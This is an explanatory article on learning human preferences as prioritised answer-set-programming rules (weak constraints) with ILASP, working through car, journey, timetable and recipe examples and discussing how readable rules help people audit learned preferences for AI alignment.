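# Learning human preferences as readable logic rules from pairwise choices

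## What does it mean to learn preferences as logic rules?

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning that models a person's tastes from their choices. Search engines use such models to reorder results for a particular user, and streaming services use them to order their films. Most of the models are neural networks or other statistical learners, which contain long arrays of numbers. A smaller group of researchers, mostly at Imperial College London and more recently at several Italian universities, has worked on a system that instead takes in the same choices and returns a short, readable list of logic rules in order of importance.

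A survey about cars shows what such a list looks like. Sixty people each compared ten cars, two at a time, and gave their preference for every pair. Four attributes described each car: body type (sedan or SUV), transmission (manual or automatic), engine capacity (from 2.5 to 6.2 litres) and fuel (hybrid or not). Law, Russo and Broda (2018), in *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples*, ran these answers through ILASP (Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs), a system they had built for learning rules of this kind. From most of the first person's answers, ILASP returned four rules, which in English come to this:

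1. Hybrid cars are better than non-hybrid cars.
2. Automatic sedans are good.
3. The smaller the engine, the better.
4. Sedans are better than SUVs.

The order of the rules matters. A lower rule applies only when two cars tie on every rule above it, so this person prefers any hybrid, even a manual SUV with the largest engine, to every car that is not a hybrid.

A neural network trained on the same answers would learn layers of numerical weights instead of rules. It would take in eight numbers, four for each car in the pair, and output which car the person prefers. Training adjusts the weights little by little until most of the outputs match the answers. Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning*, trained a network like this for each person, using that person's preferences among Italian recipes. Each network took 34 numbers per pair, 17 for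 each recipe, passed them through layers of 64 nodes and gave a probability for each of three outcomes: the person prefers the first recipe, prefers the second, or is uncertain. The links from the inputs to the first 64 nodes alone have 34 × 64 = 2,176 weights. Anyone can print them out, but no single weight corresponds to a reason such as "dislikes stewed dishes". Even the inputs are hard to interpret, because the 17 numbers that describe a recipe are statistical blends of its original features.

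A classifier (a program that sorts inputs into a few classes) is opaque in that it gives an answer for any pair, often the right one, without giving a reason. In their tutorial *Logic-based Learning of Answer Set Programs*, Law, Russo and Broda argue that this opacity keeps people from auditing what a system has learned and from taking an active part in correcting it. They develop a rival method, so they can be expected to emphasize this problem. Besides logic rules, Fossemò and colleagues count decision trees and sparse linear models (weighted sums with only a few terms) as simple enough to interpret.

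### Choices between pairs

A pairwise choice is a person's answer to the question "which of these two do you prefer?", where the answer may also be "neither". A ranking of *k* options breaks down into *k*(*k* − 1)/2 such choices, so a ranking of ten cars gives 45. This is convenient for machine learning because it turns one hard problem (put everything in order) into many easy ones of the same form.

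Pairwise comparison is less convenient for the person answering. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of options, so the hundred recipes in the Italian study would have meant 4,950 questions each. Fossemò and colleagues showed each of their 54 participants only 21 recipes, which still makes 210 pairs, and had them sort overlapping lists of ten instead of answering pair by pair. When a person's lists ordered a pair differently, the researchers could mark that pair as uncertain.

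Every ranking gives a set of pairwise choices, but not every set of pairwise choices gives a ranking, because someone may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. If "neither" is not allowed, there are 2⁴⁵ (about 35 trillion) ways to answer 45 questions about ten cars, and only 3,628,800 of them correspond to a ranking. Some people in the car survey gave circular answers, so a learner that must account for every answer will sometimes find no rules.

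Even a perfect ranking of ten cars doesn't show where an eleventh would fall. To predict choices the person has not yet made, a model has to use the cars' attributes, as the four rules and the network both do.

### Facts, examples and rules

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is the kind of machine learning whose output is a logic program: a set of facts, together with rules that derive further facts from them. Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, introduce it with four people and the question of who is happy. Alice and Bob are Lego builders, Claire and Dave are estate agents, and Alice and Claire enjoy Lego. These six facts are the background knowledge, which the user supplies before learning starts. The examples are that Alice is happy and that Bob, Claire and Dave are not. The learner searches for a hypothesis, a set of rules that, added to the background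 knowledge, makes Alice happy and nobody else. One that works is:

```
happy(A) :- lego_builder(A), enjoys_lego(A).
```

The sign `:-` stands for "if" and the comma for "and", so the rule means that A is happy if A is a Lego builder and A enjoys Lego. Both conditions are needed, because the first alone would also make Bob happy and the second alone would also make Claire happy. Because A is a variable, the rule also applies to a fifth person whom nobody has asked. Cropper and Dumančić note that a neural learner given the same four people would produce a table of numbers that weight the features.

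The learner can only build rules from the vocabulary it is given, and the user also decides in advance which forms of rule it may consider. The hypothesis space is the set of all rules that fit these limits. The car list could not have included a rule about price, even if price mattered a lot to the person answering, because price was not one of the four attributes.

Happiness in this example is a yes-or-no matter, while a preference compares one thing with another. ILASP handles comparison by way of answer set programming (ASP), a logic language in which a program describes a problem and each solution of the problem is an answer set, a set of facts that satisfies the program's rules. Law, Russo and Broda (2020), in *The ILASP System for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs*, illustrate this with three coins and two rules:

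```
heads(C) :- coin(C), not tails(C).
tails(C) :- coin(C), not heads(C).
```

A coin shows heads if nothing makes it show tails, and vice versa. These rules look circular, but ASP resolves this by testing candidate sets of facts. For each candidate, the test deletes every rule with a "not" condition that the candidate contradicts, removes the "not" conditions from the remaining rules, and derives everything that follows from them. If the result is exactly the candidate, the candidate is an answer set.

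For a single coin, the candidate "heads" passes. The second rule is removed because it requires that the coin not show heads, and the first is reduced to "a coin shows heads", which gives back the candidate. The candidate "heads and tails together" fails because both rules are removed, so nothing follows about how the coin lands. "Neither heads nor tails" also fails, because both rules remain and produce both facts. Each coin therefore lands exactly one way, and three coins have eight answer sets. ILASP learned these two rules from just two throws, and the first coin came up heads in both.

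So far, the eight answer sets rank equally. ASP can rank some above others using weak constraints, which are rules that add a penalty to every answer set that matches their conditions but don't exclude any. The four rules about cars are weak constraints. The facts about each car make up one answer set, and the person should prefer the car with the lower penalty.

### From ratings to rankings

ILP took shape in the early 1990s, and one of its early applications learned from pairs, though these compared the chemical activity of drugs rather than people's preferences. Cropper and Dumančić describe how the ILP system Golem received pairs of drugs in which the first was more active than the second, along with facts about their chemical structure, and returned rules for when one drug is better than another.

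Researchers became interested in taste with the arrival of online shopping. In 2001 Dastani, Jacobs and colleagues argued in *Modeling User Preferences and Mediating Agents in Electronic Commerce* that a software agent acting for a buyer or seller needs a model of that person. They and others used general-purpose ILP systems such as TILDE and Aleph to learn that model.

Law, Russo and Broda (2015), in *Learning Weak Constraints in Answer Set Programming*, saw a limitation in this work because it had learned ratings, such as good, poor and bad. Ratings are little help to someone who must choose among many good options. Their running example was an academic scheduling admissions interviews. The academic may be more comfortable interviewing for one course than for another and may dislike having many interviews on one day. The academic may also care more about the course than about the crowded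 day, which three labels cannot express well.

Researchers had trained neural networks to rank from pairs years earlier, but learning rules from pairs was harder. Existing learners for ASP took examples of what should or should not be an answer set, which weak constraints do not affect. Adding a weak constraint to a hypothesis therefore doesn't change how well it fits the examples. These learners search for the shortest hypothesis that fits, so they never include one. Law and colleagues introduced the ordering example, which presents two partial solutions, such as two half-filled timetables, and marks the first as better. Their framework was the first that could learn weak constraints, and they named the algorithm ILASP2.

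Rules can also be learned from pairs without weak constraints. In 2017 Qomariyah and Kazakov applied Aleph to the car survey and learned rules of the form "car X is better than car Y if…", with no order of importance among them. These rules are also readable, but one rule can put X above Y while another puts Y above X. Weak constraints prevent this because they rank cars by penalty, and two cars cannot each have a lower penalty than the other. A list of weak constraints therefore always gives a consistent ranking, with ties, even if the person's own answers were inconsistent.

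### Why readable preferences matter for alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, which includes finding out what people want. This work also often uses pairwise choices. Developers ask people which of two chatbot answers is better, train a neural network to predict the choices, and then train the chatbot to earn high scores from that network. Errors in the learned preferences carry over into the chatbot's behaviour.

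Researchers usually judge a preference model by its test accuracy, the share of choices held back from training that it predicts correctly. A model can score well on this measure and still be wrong about the person. Suppose all the hybrids in the car survey had had 2.5-litre engines and all the other cars 3.5-litre ones. "Hybrids first" and "small engines first" would then agree on all 45 pairs, so no choice of test pairs could distinguish them. They would disagree only about a new car, such as a hybrid with a 6.2-litre engine. If the model is a written rule, the person can see which of the two was learned and object before such a car appears. The mistake is much harder to spot in a model with 2,176 weights.

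The choice of test pairs can also make a model look better than it is. If the training data contain A over B and B over C, then A over C follows from them, and predicting it tests the model very little. Law and colleagues made this criticism of the standard experiment on the car survey, where the held-back pairs often follow from the rest. They added a harder version that holds back every pair involving one particular car.

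It also matters whether the rules are meant to match a person's preferences or another model's outputs. In part of their study, Fossemò and colleagues learned rules from a network's outputs instead of from people's answers, then compared the rules with the same people's ratings of ingredients and cooking methods. Some ways of simplifying the data made the rules agree more with the network but less with the people's ratings. Someone who checked only agreement with the network would have seen an improvement.

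Fossemò and colleagues argue that rules translate easily into ordinary language, so even non-experts can check a model for bias or prejudice. If they are right, this would be an advantage for alignment. So far it is only an argument, and the experiments with weak constraints have concerned cars, sushi, recipes, journeys and interview timetables. These have a few attributes that somebody has already listed, while the values people might want an AI system to follow come with no such list.

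The method's usefulness therefore depends on three questions. How does a learner turn a set of choices, some of them contradictory, into a short ordered list of rules? How accurate are those rules compared with neural networks and other opaque learners? And can a person who reads the list catch its mistakes, or are readable rules harder to check than they look?

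## What does a prioritised rule say, and how does it rank options?

The English version of the four car rules leaves some questions open. If automatic sedans are good, how good are they? Could a small enough engine make up for a manual gearbox? The rules that ILASP returned give definite answers. Law and colleagues print them like this:

```
:~ fuel(2). [1@4]
:~ body(1), transmission(2). [-1@3]
:~ engine_cap(V0). [V0@2, V0]
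:~ body(1). [-1@1]
```

The numbers in round brackets are codes from the survey data. `fuel(2)` means the car is not a hybrid, `body(1)` means it is a sedan and `transmission(2)` means it is an automatic. The variable `V0` stands for the engine's capacity.

### The parts of a rule

All four rules have the same form:

```
:~ body. [weight@level, terms]
```

The sign `:~` marks a weak constraint, and `:-` marks a hard one. The hard constraint `:- fuel(2).` would exclude every car that is not a hybrid.

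The body is the list of conditions before the full stop. It is unrelated to the car attribute `body`. An option matches the rule only if it meets all the conditions. A condition can also be negative, such as `not body(1)`, or a comparison, such as `C > 3`.

The weight is the cost that a match adds. It can be a fixed whole number or a variable, as in the engine rule, where the cost is the engine size. A negative weight is a reward. The number after the `@` is the priority level, and higher levels are more important, so the hybrid rule at level 4 comes first. Only the order of the levels matters, so 40, 30, 20 and 10 would give the same ranking. The terms at the end determine which matches count separately, which makes no difference to the car rules but matters a great deal for options such as timetables.

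*ASP-Core-2 Input Language Format* (Calimeri, Faber and colleagues, 2019) sets out this notation as a standard for ASP solvers, the programs that compute answer sets. Solver competitions have used it since 2013, and *EZSMT Version 3, Matured* (2026) describes a solver that still follows it.

To work out costs under the standard, a solver first replaces each variable with every value it could take. The engine rule becomes five rules, one for each engine size in the survey. The solver then collects the square bracket of every rule whose conditions hold for the option, drops any duplicate brackets, and adds up the weights separately for each level:

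cost(*A*, *l*) = the sum of *w* over all the different brackets [*w*@*l*, terms] that option *A* matches

Option *A* is better than option *B* if there is a level *l* where cost(*A*, *l*) < cost(*B*, *l*) and the two have equal costs at every level above *l*. This works like alphabetical order, where the first letter that differs determines which word comes first.

### Ranking four cars

The four cars below are invented, but their attributes come from the survey. The standard adds up only whole-number weights, so the table gives engine sizes in tenths of a litre.

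| Car | Level 4: not a hybrid | Level 3: automatic sedan | Level 2: engine size | Level 1: sedan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: hybrid automatic sedan, 4.5 L | 0 | −1 | 45 | −1 |
| B: hybrid manual sedan, 3.5 L | 0 | 0 | 35 | −1 |
| C: hybrid manual SUV, 3.5 L | 0 | 0 | 35 | 0 |
| D: non-hybrid automatic sedan, 2.5 L | 1 | −1 | 25 | −1 |

The ranking is A, B, C, D. Car A beats B at level 3, so B's smaller engine doesn't affect their order. B and C have equal costs down to level 1, where the reward for sedans puts B ahead. D loses to all three at level 4, even though it has the smallest engine and earns both rewards.

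If C had an automatic gearbox, its costs would stay the same, because the rules cover transmission only for sedans. According to these rules, the buyer does not care whether an SUV is manual or automatic.

The four attributes allow 2 × 2 × 5 × 2 = 40 different cars, which form 780 pairs. The hybrid rule decides 400 of these pairs, the engine rule 200, the automatic-sedan rule 150 and the sedan rule only 20. The last 10 are ties. The sedan rule applies only when a manual sedan is compared with an SUV that has the same fuel type and engine, even though "sedans are better than SUVs" looks as general as "hybrids are better than non-hybrids". Higher rules decide every other pairing of a sedan with an SUV.

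Costs only serve to compare options. Lierler (2022) proves in *An Abstract View on Optimizations in Propositional Frameworks* that replacing a reward for meeting a condition with an equal cost for failing it doesn't change which options are best. The sedan rule could therefore be written as `:~ body(2). [1@1]`, a cost for SUVs, so "likes sedans" and "dislikes SUVs" are the same preference here. Multiplying every weight by ten doesn't change the ranking either. The rules therefore don't show how strongly the buyer prefers one car to another, or whether the buyer would want any of them.

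### What the terms count

A car has one engine and one body type, so each of the four rules can match it only once. A timetable can hold several interviews, and a rule about interviews can match it several times. Law and colleagues illustrate this with a small timetable that has two slots on Monday and two on Tuesday, each of which may or may not hold an interview. They compare three rules with the same condition and different terms:

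```
W1:  :~ assign(D, S). [1@1]
W2:  :~ assign(D, S). [1@1, D]
W3:  :~ assign(D, S). [1@1, D, S]
```

The condition `assign(D, S)` means there is an interview on day D in slot S. Under W1, every interview produces the same bracket, `[1@1]`. The solver drops duplicates, so the total penalty is 1 however many interviews there are. Under W2, the bracket includes the day, so each day with an interview adds 1 to the penalty. Under W3, it includes the day and the slot, so each interview adds 1.

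| Timetable | W1 | W2 | W3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interviews | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One on Monday | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two on Monday | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| One on Monday, one on Tuesday | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| All four slots | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The empty timetable is best under all three rules. W1 treats the other 15 timetables as equal. W2 puts the 6 that use a single day ahead of the 9 that use both, and W3 ranks all 15 by number of interviews. If an academic prefers two interviews on Monday to one on each day, only W2 accounts for that choice, because the two timetables tie under W1 and W3.

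Dropping duplicates is a convention of the standard. Weak constraints in the older convention of *The DLV System for Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* have no terms, and every matching case adds its weight, so a rule written like W1 would count in DLV as W3 does here.

Leaving out a term can also spoil a total. ILASP's *Ordering Examples*, a page of the system's documentation, has three rules for someone choosing between journeys. The traveller wants, in order of importance, as few walks as possible through areas with a high crime rating, as few buses as possible, and as little walking as possible. The rule about total walking looks like this, where L is the number of a leg of the journey and D is its length:

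```
:~ leg_mode(L, walk), leg_distance(L, D). [D@1, L, D]
```

Without L in the bracket, two walks of length 500 would both produce `[500@1, 500]`, and the total would be 500 instead of 1,000.

One sample journey in the documentation is a walk of 500 through a fairly safe area followed by a bus, with costs of 0, 1 and 500 from the top level down. Another is a bus followed by a walk of 1,000 through an area with the highest crime rating, with costs of 1, 1 and 1,000. Two others use two buses each and no walking, so both have costs of 0, 2 and 0. The journey with the short walk ranks first, the two bus-only journeys tie for second, and the journey with the dangerous walk ranks last.

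ILASP fills in the terms of the rules it learns. The first term is always a number that identifies the rule, and the rest are all the variables in its conditions (Law, 2018, *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs*). The hybrid rule in full is `:~ fuel(2). [1@4, 2]`, where the final 2 is the identifier. The identifier keeps separate rules from being counted as one. If one rule rewarded sedans by 1 and another rewarded automatics by 1, both at level 1, then without identifiers both would produce the bracket `[-1@1]`, and an automatic sedan would earn one reward instead of two.

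ILASP lists every variable, so with the condition `assign(D, S)` it can learn a rule that counts like W3, but not one that counts like W1 or W2. To let it count days, the user could define a new fact in the background knowledge, such as `busy(D)` for any day with an interview.

ILASP can discourage crowded days without that extra fact. In their interview example, Law and colleagues give a rule that adds a penalty of 1 for every pair of different slots filled on the same day. It counts each pair in both orders, so a day with *n* interviews has a penalty of *n*(*n* − 1), which is 0 for one interview, 2 for two and 6 for three. Under this rule, one day with three interviews is as bad as three days with two each, which may not be what the academic meant.

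### Which preferences fit this form

Weak constraints give a consistent ranking because of how cost is defined. If each option has one answer set, it has one cost at each level, so any two options either tie at every level or are ranked by the highest level at which their costs differ. The ranking also has no cycles. Suppose A beats B at one level and B beats C at the same or another level. Above the higher of these levels, all three options have equal costs. At the higher level itself, A costs no more than B and B costs no more than C, with a strict difference in at least one case, so A beats C. Correspondingly, Law and colleagues prove that no hypothesis can satisfy examples that require A to beat B, B to beat C and C to beat A, even when the learner may use any rule.

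Ties cause a less obvious problem. If A ties with B and B ties with C, then A must tie with C, but human indifference often doesn't work this way. A buyer may not care about the difference between a 2.5-litre engine and a 3.5-litre one, or between any other neighbouring sizes, and still clearly prefer 2.5 litres to 6.2. Rules that reproduce all the "neither" answers would have to rank the smallest and largest engines as equal.

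The costs also depend only on the option itself, so the other options on offer cannot change the order of two cars. Weak constraints therefore cannot represent a buyer who always takes the middle engine size. This buyer takes 3.5 litres when offered 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5, but takes 4.5 when offered 3.5, 4.5 and 5.5. The first choice requires 3.5 litres to have a lower cost than 4.5, and the second requires the reverse. The user could add a fact such as "has the middle engine size on this menu" to each car's description, but the same car would then count as a different option on each menu.

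This assumes that each option has one answer set, as the cars in the survey and the sample journeys do. A half-filled timetable may have several, because each way of filling in the rest has its own answer set and penalties. Complete timetables still form a ranking, but half-filled ones may not. If "A is better than B" means only that some completion of A beats some completion of B, then A and B can each be better than the other.

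### Priorities and trade-offs

No gain at a lower level can make up for a loss at a higher one. Law and colleagues give the example of ranking journeys first by shortest walking distance and then by lowest cost. Under these rules, a journey with 399 metres of walking beats one with 400 metres even if the ticket costs a hundred times as much. Two journeys rarely involve exactly the same amount of walking, so the cost would almost never matter. When a rule near the top of a list compares a finely graded quantity, the rules below it seldom affect the ranking. The engine rule in the middle of the car list limits the lower rules less, because there are only five engine sizes and many cars tie.

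Costs at the same level do trade off against each other. Suppose a buyer had these two rules, again with engine sizes in tenths of a litre:

```
:~ fuel(2). [20@1]
:~ engine_cap(V0). [V0@1, V0]
```

For this buyer, a hybrid is worth two litres of engine capacity. A 4.5-litre hybrid has a penalty of 45, so it ranks above a 3.5-litre non-hybrid (35 + 20 = 55) and ties with a 2.5-litre one (25 + 20 = 45). Within a single priority level, the rules form a weighted sum with fixed trade-offs.

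If the options have only finitely many possible costs, a weighted sum can also reproduce the levels. Lierler gives a construction and proves that it works. It begins by turning every reward into a cost for the opposite condition, so that no weight is negative. For each level *i*, let *M*(*i*) be 1 plus the sum of all the weights at that level, counting every value a variable can take. No option's cost at level *i* can then reach *M*(*i*). Next, multiply the weights at level *i* by

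*f*(*i*) = *M*(1) × *M*(2) × … × *M*(*i* − 1), with *f*(1) = 1

and put all the rules at one level. The multipliers work like the places in an ordinary number, where 300 is more than 299 because the tens and units can never add up to another hundred.

In the car rules, level 1 becomes a cost of 1 for SUVs, so *M*(1) = 2. The engine sizes at level 2 add up to 25 + 35 + 45 + 55 + 62 = 222, so *M*(2) = 223. Level 3 becomes a cost of 1 for every car that is not an automatic sedan, so *M*(3) = 2. The multipliers from level 1 to level 4 are 1, 2, 446 and 892, and a car's total cost is:

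892 if it is not a hybrid + 446 if it is not an automatic sedan + 2 × engine size + 1 if it is an SUV

The four cars in the table now have costs of 90, 516, 517 and 942, which gives the same order as before. The worst possible hybrid, an SUV with a 6.2-litre engine, has a cost of 571, while the best non-hybrid has a cost of 942. Smaller multipliers would also work here because each car has only one engine, but the construction doesn't rely on that. It only works if the lower-priority costs have an upper limit. If engines could be any size, no fixed cost for non-hybrids would be large enough to rank every hybrid ahead of them.

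Lierler concludes that levels are "syntactic sugar", meaning that they make rules easier to write but don't let the language express anything new. For any finite set of options, a single numerical score can reproduce the ranking given by a list of prioritised rules, and a neural network could compute that score. Levels also make rules easier to read. A person can understand "hybrids first" at a glance, but to see that the weight of 892 has the same effect, they must check that the other weights can never add up to as much.

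In the car experiment, ILASP could not learn a trade-off between two rules, because Law ran it with a setting that speeds up the search by allowing only one rule at each level. This setting forced the four rules into a strict order of importance, so we can't infer from the result that the buyer made no trade-offs. ILASP would also have learned a strict order for a buyer who considered a hybrid worth two litres of engine capacity.

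The rules could not mention a particular engine size either, because the experiment's declarations allowed engine size only as a variable. ILASP could learn that a buyer prefers smaller engines or larger ones, but not that a buyer likes 3.5 litres best. That preference is consistent, and a single weak constraint, `:~ engine_cap(35). [-1@1]`, would reward the favourite size. ILASP could not have learned this constraint from any set of answers, because the constraint was not in the hypothesis space.

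## How are a person's choices turned into a learning task?

To learn someone's preferences with ILASP, the user writes a text file called a learning task. It contains the person's choices, a description of every option, and a list of what a rule may contain. According to ILASP's *Specifying a Learning Task*, every task consists of background knowledge, examples, and a language bias, which defines the hypothesis space.

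The task below is small but complete. Its four journeys and two choices come from ILASP's documentation. The declarations at the end come from *Details of the Hypothesis Spaces used in Inductive Learning of Answer Set* by Law, Russo and Broda, with two names shortened. The background knowledge is empty because the facts given for each journey are enough.

```
% The options
#pos(eg_a, {}, {}, {
  leg_mode(1, walk). leg_crime_rating(1, 2). leg_distance(1, 500).
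  leg_mode(2, bus).  leg_crime_rating(2, 4). leg_distance(2, 3000).
}).
#pos(eg_b, {}, {}, {
  leg_mode(1, bus).  leg_crime_rating(1, 2). leg_distance(1, 4000).
  leg_mode(2, walk). leg_crime_rating(2, 5). leg_distance(2, 1000).
}).
#pos(eg_c, {}, {}, {
  leg_mode(1, bus).  leg_crime_rating(1, 2). leg_distance(1, 400).
  leg_mode(2, bus).  leg_crime_rating(2, 4). leg_distance(2, 3000).
}).
#pos(eg_d, {}, {}, {
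  leg_mode(1, bus).  leg_crime_rating(1, 5). leg_distance(1, 2000).
  leg_mode(2, bus).  leg_crime_rating(2, 1). leg_distance(2, 2000).
}).
```

% The choices
#brave_ordering(eg_a, eg_b, <).
#brave_ordering(eg_c, eg_d, =).

% What a rule may contain
#modeo(1, leg_mode(var(leg), const(mode)), (positive)).
#modeo(1, leg_crime_rating(var(leg), var(rating)), (positive)).
#modeo(1, var(rating) > const(rating)).
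#modeo(1, leg_distance(var(leg), var(distance)), (positive)).
#constant(mode, walk).    #constant(mode, bus).
#constant(mode, bicycle). #constant(mode, car).
#constant(rating, 1).     #constant(rating, 2).
#constant(rating, 3).     #constant(rating, 4).
#weight(1).
#weight(distance).
#maxp(3).
#maxv(2).
```

### Describing the options

Each `#pos` block describes one journey. Journey `eg_a` is a walk of 500 through an area with a crime rating of 2, followed by a bus ride of 3,000 through an area rated 4. Crime ratings range from 0 to 5.

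In ILASP, `#pos` introduces a positive example. As ILASP's *Partial Interpretations* explains, a positive example requires the learned program to have at least one answer set that contains certain facts and lacks certain others. The first two pairs of braces list these facts. Both are empty here, so any answer set will do. The third pair holds the context, which is extra background knowledge for this example alone. These four examples therefore don't constrain what is learned and only give each journey a name and a description, so that the choices can refer to it.

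Contexts keep the facts about each journey separate. If the user put all the facts into the shared background knowledge, leg 1 would be both a walk and a bus ride. *Iterative Learning of Answer Set Programs from Context Dependent Examples* (Law, Russo and Broda, 2016) introduced contexts partly for tasks like this one. Distances can take so many values that nobody could list every possible journey in advance, but contexts need to cover only the journeys the person has compared.

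Contexts make tasks easier to write but don't extend what ILASP can learn. Law and colleagues prove this by turning contexts into ordinary background knowledge. They give each example a label and add that label as a condition to every fact in the example's context. They also add a rule that makes exactly one label true in each answer set, so each answer set describes a single journey.

A context can contain facts and rules but not weak constraints. Law's user manual for ILASP explains that two options would otherwise be judged by different weak constraints, and that there seems to be no use for such a comparison. The same weak constraints must therefore account for all of a person's choices. If a traveller avoids walking only when it rains, the user can add the fact `raining` to both journeys in every choice made on a wet day, and allow it as a condition in the weak constraints.

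### Recording the choices

Each pairwise choice becomes one ordering example. The first ordering example in the task records that the traveller prefers `eg_a` to `eg_b`, and the second records that the traveller likes `eg_c` and `eg_d` equally. Encoding one person's answers in the car survey would take ten positive examples and 45 ordering examples.

The sign `<` compares penalties, so the preferred option goes on the left, where the penalty is lower. Fossemò and colleagues warn that this reverses the usual notation in preference learning, where the similar sign ≻ points away from the preferred option. A user who confused the two would record every strict choice backwards, and ILASP could then learn the opposite of what the person wants. The other operators are `>`, `<=`, `>=`, `=` and `!=`.

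A traveller who answers "neither" may find the two journeys equally good or may be unable to decide. The operator `=` suits only the first case, because it requires the two journeys to have equal costs at every priority level. In the second case, the user can leave the pair out, and ILASP may then rank the two journeys either way.

The user can also attach a penalty to an example, which is the price a hypothesis pays for getting it wrong. ILASP's *Noisy Examples* gives the notation:

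```
#brave_ordering(choice1@1, eg_a, eg_b, <).
```

Here `choice1` is the example's name and 1 is its penalty. An example without a penalty is compulsory, so a task made up of compulsory examples has no solution if they contradict each other. In their journey experiments, Law and colleagues gave each choice a penalty of 1 and made the journey examples compulsory. Making the journey examples compulsory is harmless because every hypothesis made up of weak constraints satisfies them.

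A task without ordering examples can't produce a preference. If the user deleted the two choices from the file, the four journeys would satisfy their examples with no rules, so ILASP, which looks for the shortest hypothesis that fits, would return an empty hypothesis. Negative examples wouldn't help, because they describe answer sets that must not exist. They could make a journey impossible, but they couldn't rank it below another.

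### Brave and cautious orderings

The word "brave" in `#brave_ordering` matters only when an option leaves something open, as a half-filled timetable does. Law and colleagues explain it with the small timetable that has two slots on Monday and two on Tuesday. Suppose an academic prefers the first of these to the second:

- interviews in both Monday slots and none on Tuesday
- interviews in the first slot on each day, with the second slots undecided

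The first description fits only one timetable. The second fits four, because each of the two undecided slots may or may not hold an interview.

A hypothesis *bravely* respects the ordering if at least one timetable that fits the first description is better than at least one that fits the second. It *cautiously* respects the ordering if every timetable that fits the first is better than every timetable that fits the second. The rules W1, W2 and W3, which charge for having any interviews, for each day used and for each interview, give different results:

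| Timetable | W1 | W2 | W3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred: both Monday slots | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| First slot on each day | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| The same, plus the second Monday slot | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| The same, plus the second Tuesday slot instead | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| All four slots | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Respects the ordering bravely? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Respects the ordering cautiously? | No | Yes | No |

W3 fails the cautious test because of a single tie. The preferred timetable and the one in the second row both have two interviews.

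When a real academic compares two half-filled timetables, the user has to decide whether the answer supports a cautious or a brave ordering. But in their experiment, Law and colleagues generated the choices from known rules, so they could check whether an ordering held for every pair of completions. They recorded it as cautious if it did and as brave if it didn't.

Law and colleagues also varied how much of each timetable the examples filled in. Examples that filled in half of the nine slots or fewer were of little use, and accuracy peaked when the examples filled in about 90%. Their explanation is that a cautious ordering with more gaps covers more pairs of timetables, so ILASP learns more from it, but it is also less likely to hold for every pair.

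Brave and cautious orderings are the same when options are fully described. Each journey has exactly one answer set, so comparing two journeys involves only one pair of answer sets, and "at least one pair" means the same as "every pair". The journey task therefore needs only brave orderings.

### Declaring what a rule may contain

The user can write out every candidate rule by hand, and ILASP's *Explicitly Defining the Hypothesis Space* shows how. Most users instead write declarations like those at the end of the task, and ILASP generates the rules from them.

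Each `#modeo` line allows one kind of condition in the body of a weak constraint. The placeholder `var(leg)` stands for a variable, and `const(mode)` stands for one of the modes of transport on the `#constant` lines, so `leg_mode(L, walk)` is allowed, but `leg_mode(L, train)` isn't, because the user has not declared trains. The number 1 at the start means that a rule can use the condition at most once, and the option `positive` means that the condition can't have "not" in front of it.

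The `#weight` lines limit the penalty for a match. `#weight(1)` allows a fixed penalty of 1. `#weight(distance)` allows the length of a leg, with a plus or minus sign, so ILASP can learn a preference for shorter or longer legs. The fixed weight −1 is missing, so ILASP can learn a fixed penalty for each bus ride but not a fixed reward.

`#maxp(3)` allows three priority levels, numbered 1 to 3. Law's manual defines `#maxp` as the number of levels, although Fossemò and colleagues describe it as the number of weak constraints. Several rules can share a level, so `#maxp` limits the number of rules only when ILASP runs with the setting from the car experiment, which allows one rule per level.

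`#maxv(2)` allows at most two different variables in each rule. ILASP also limits the whole hypothesis to a size of 15 unless the user raises the limit, according to its *Mode Declarations*.

### What ILASP learns from the task

The two choices in the task require only one rule:

```
:~ leg_mode(L, walk), leg_distance(L, D). [D@1, L, D]
```

In words, the traveller wants to walk the shortest possible distance. Journey `eg_a` has 500 of walking and `eg_b` has 1,000, while `eg_c` and `eg_d` have none, so they tie. No rule with a single condition fits both choices. Total distance, for example, explains why `eg_a` beats `eg_b`, but not why `eg_c` and `eg_d` tie, since their totals are 3,400 and 4,000.

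Penalties could change this result, because ILASP would then minimize the number of conditions in its rules plus the penalties for the examples they get wrong. If the first choice had a penalty of 1, an empty list of rules would have a total of 1, because all journeys would tie and only the first choice would be wrong. The walking rule has two conditions, so its total would be 2, and ILASP would return the empty list.

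Now suppose both choices are compulsory again, and the traveller also prefers `eg_a` to `eg_c` and `eg_c` to `eg_b`. The walking rule no longer fits, because `eg_c` involves no walking and would come ahead of `eg_a`. Two rules can reproduce all four choices:

1. Avoid walking through areas with a crime rating above 3.
2. Take as few buses as possible.

So can two others:

1. Avoid taking buses through areas with a crime rating of 2 or lower.
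2. Take as few walks as possible.

The two lists rank these four journeys identically, although the second is an odd set of preferences. Both lists have four conditions and no shorter list fits, so nothing in the task favours the first. To favour it, the user would have to ask about more journeys or add `positive` to the declaration for comparisons, which would rule out "not above 2" and so remove the second list from the hypothesis space.

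ILASP's documentation includes a task with more choices, from which ILASP learns the three rules used earlier to rank the sample journeys: as few dangerous walks as possible, then as few buses, then as little walking.

### How much the user decides in advance

A rule can only use attributes that the user has recorded and declared, so price could not appear in the rules from the car survey. When an attribute is missing, ILASP can only find a substitute among the attributes it has. If a traveller always takes the cheapest journey but price is missing, ILASP might learn a preference for taking few buses, and a person reading that rule might not realize that price was the reason.

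The declarations can also leave out individual values. In the manual's timetable task, each interview slot belongs to one of two courses, `c1` and `c2`, but the declarations include only `c2`. ILASP uses four choices to learn that the academic wants to avoid interviews for `c2`, but it could not have learned a rule that mentions `c1`. For the sushi experiment, Law and colleagues left out three of the twelve categories because their data contained no dishes from those three. The learned rules therefore can't refer to those categories, even if such a dish appears later.

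Numbers must be integers, because ILASP's grammar has no decimals. Rounding can make different values equal. For example, engines of 4.46 and 4.54 litres would both become 45 in tenths of a litre.

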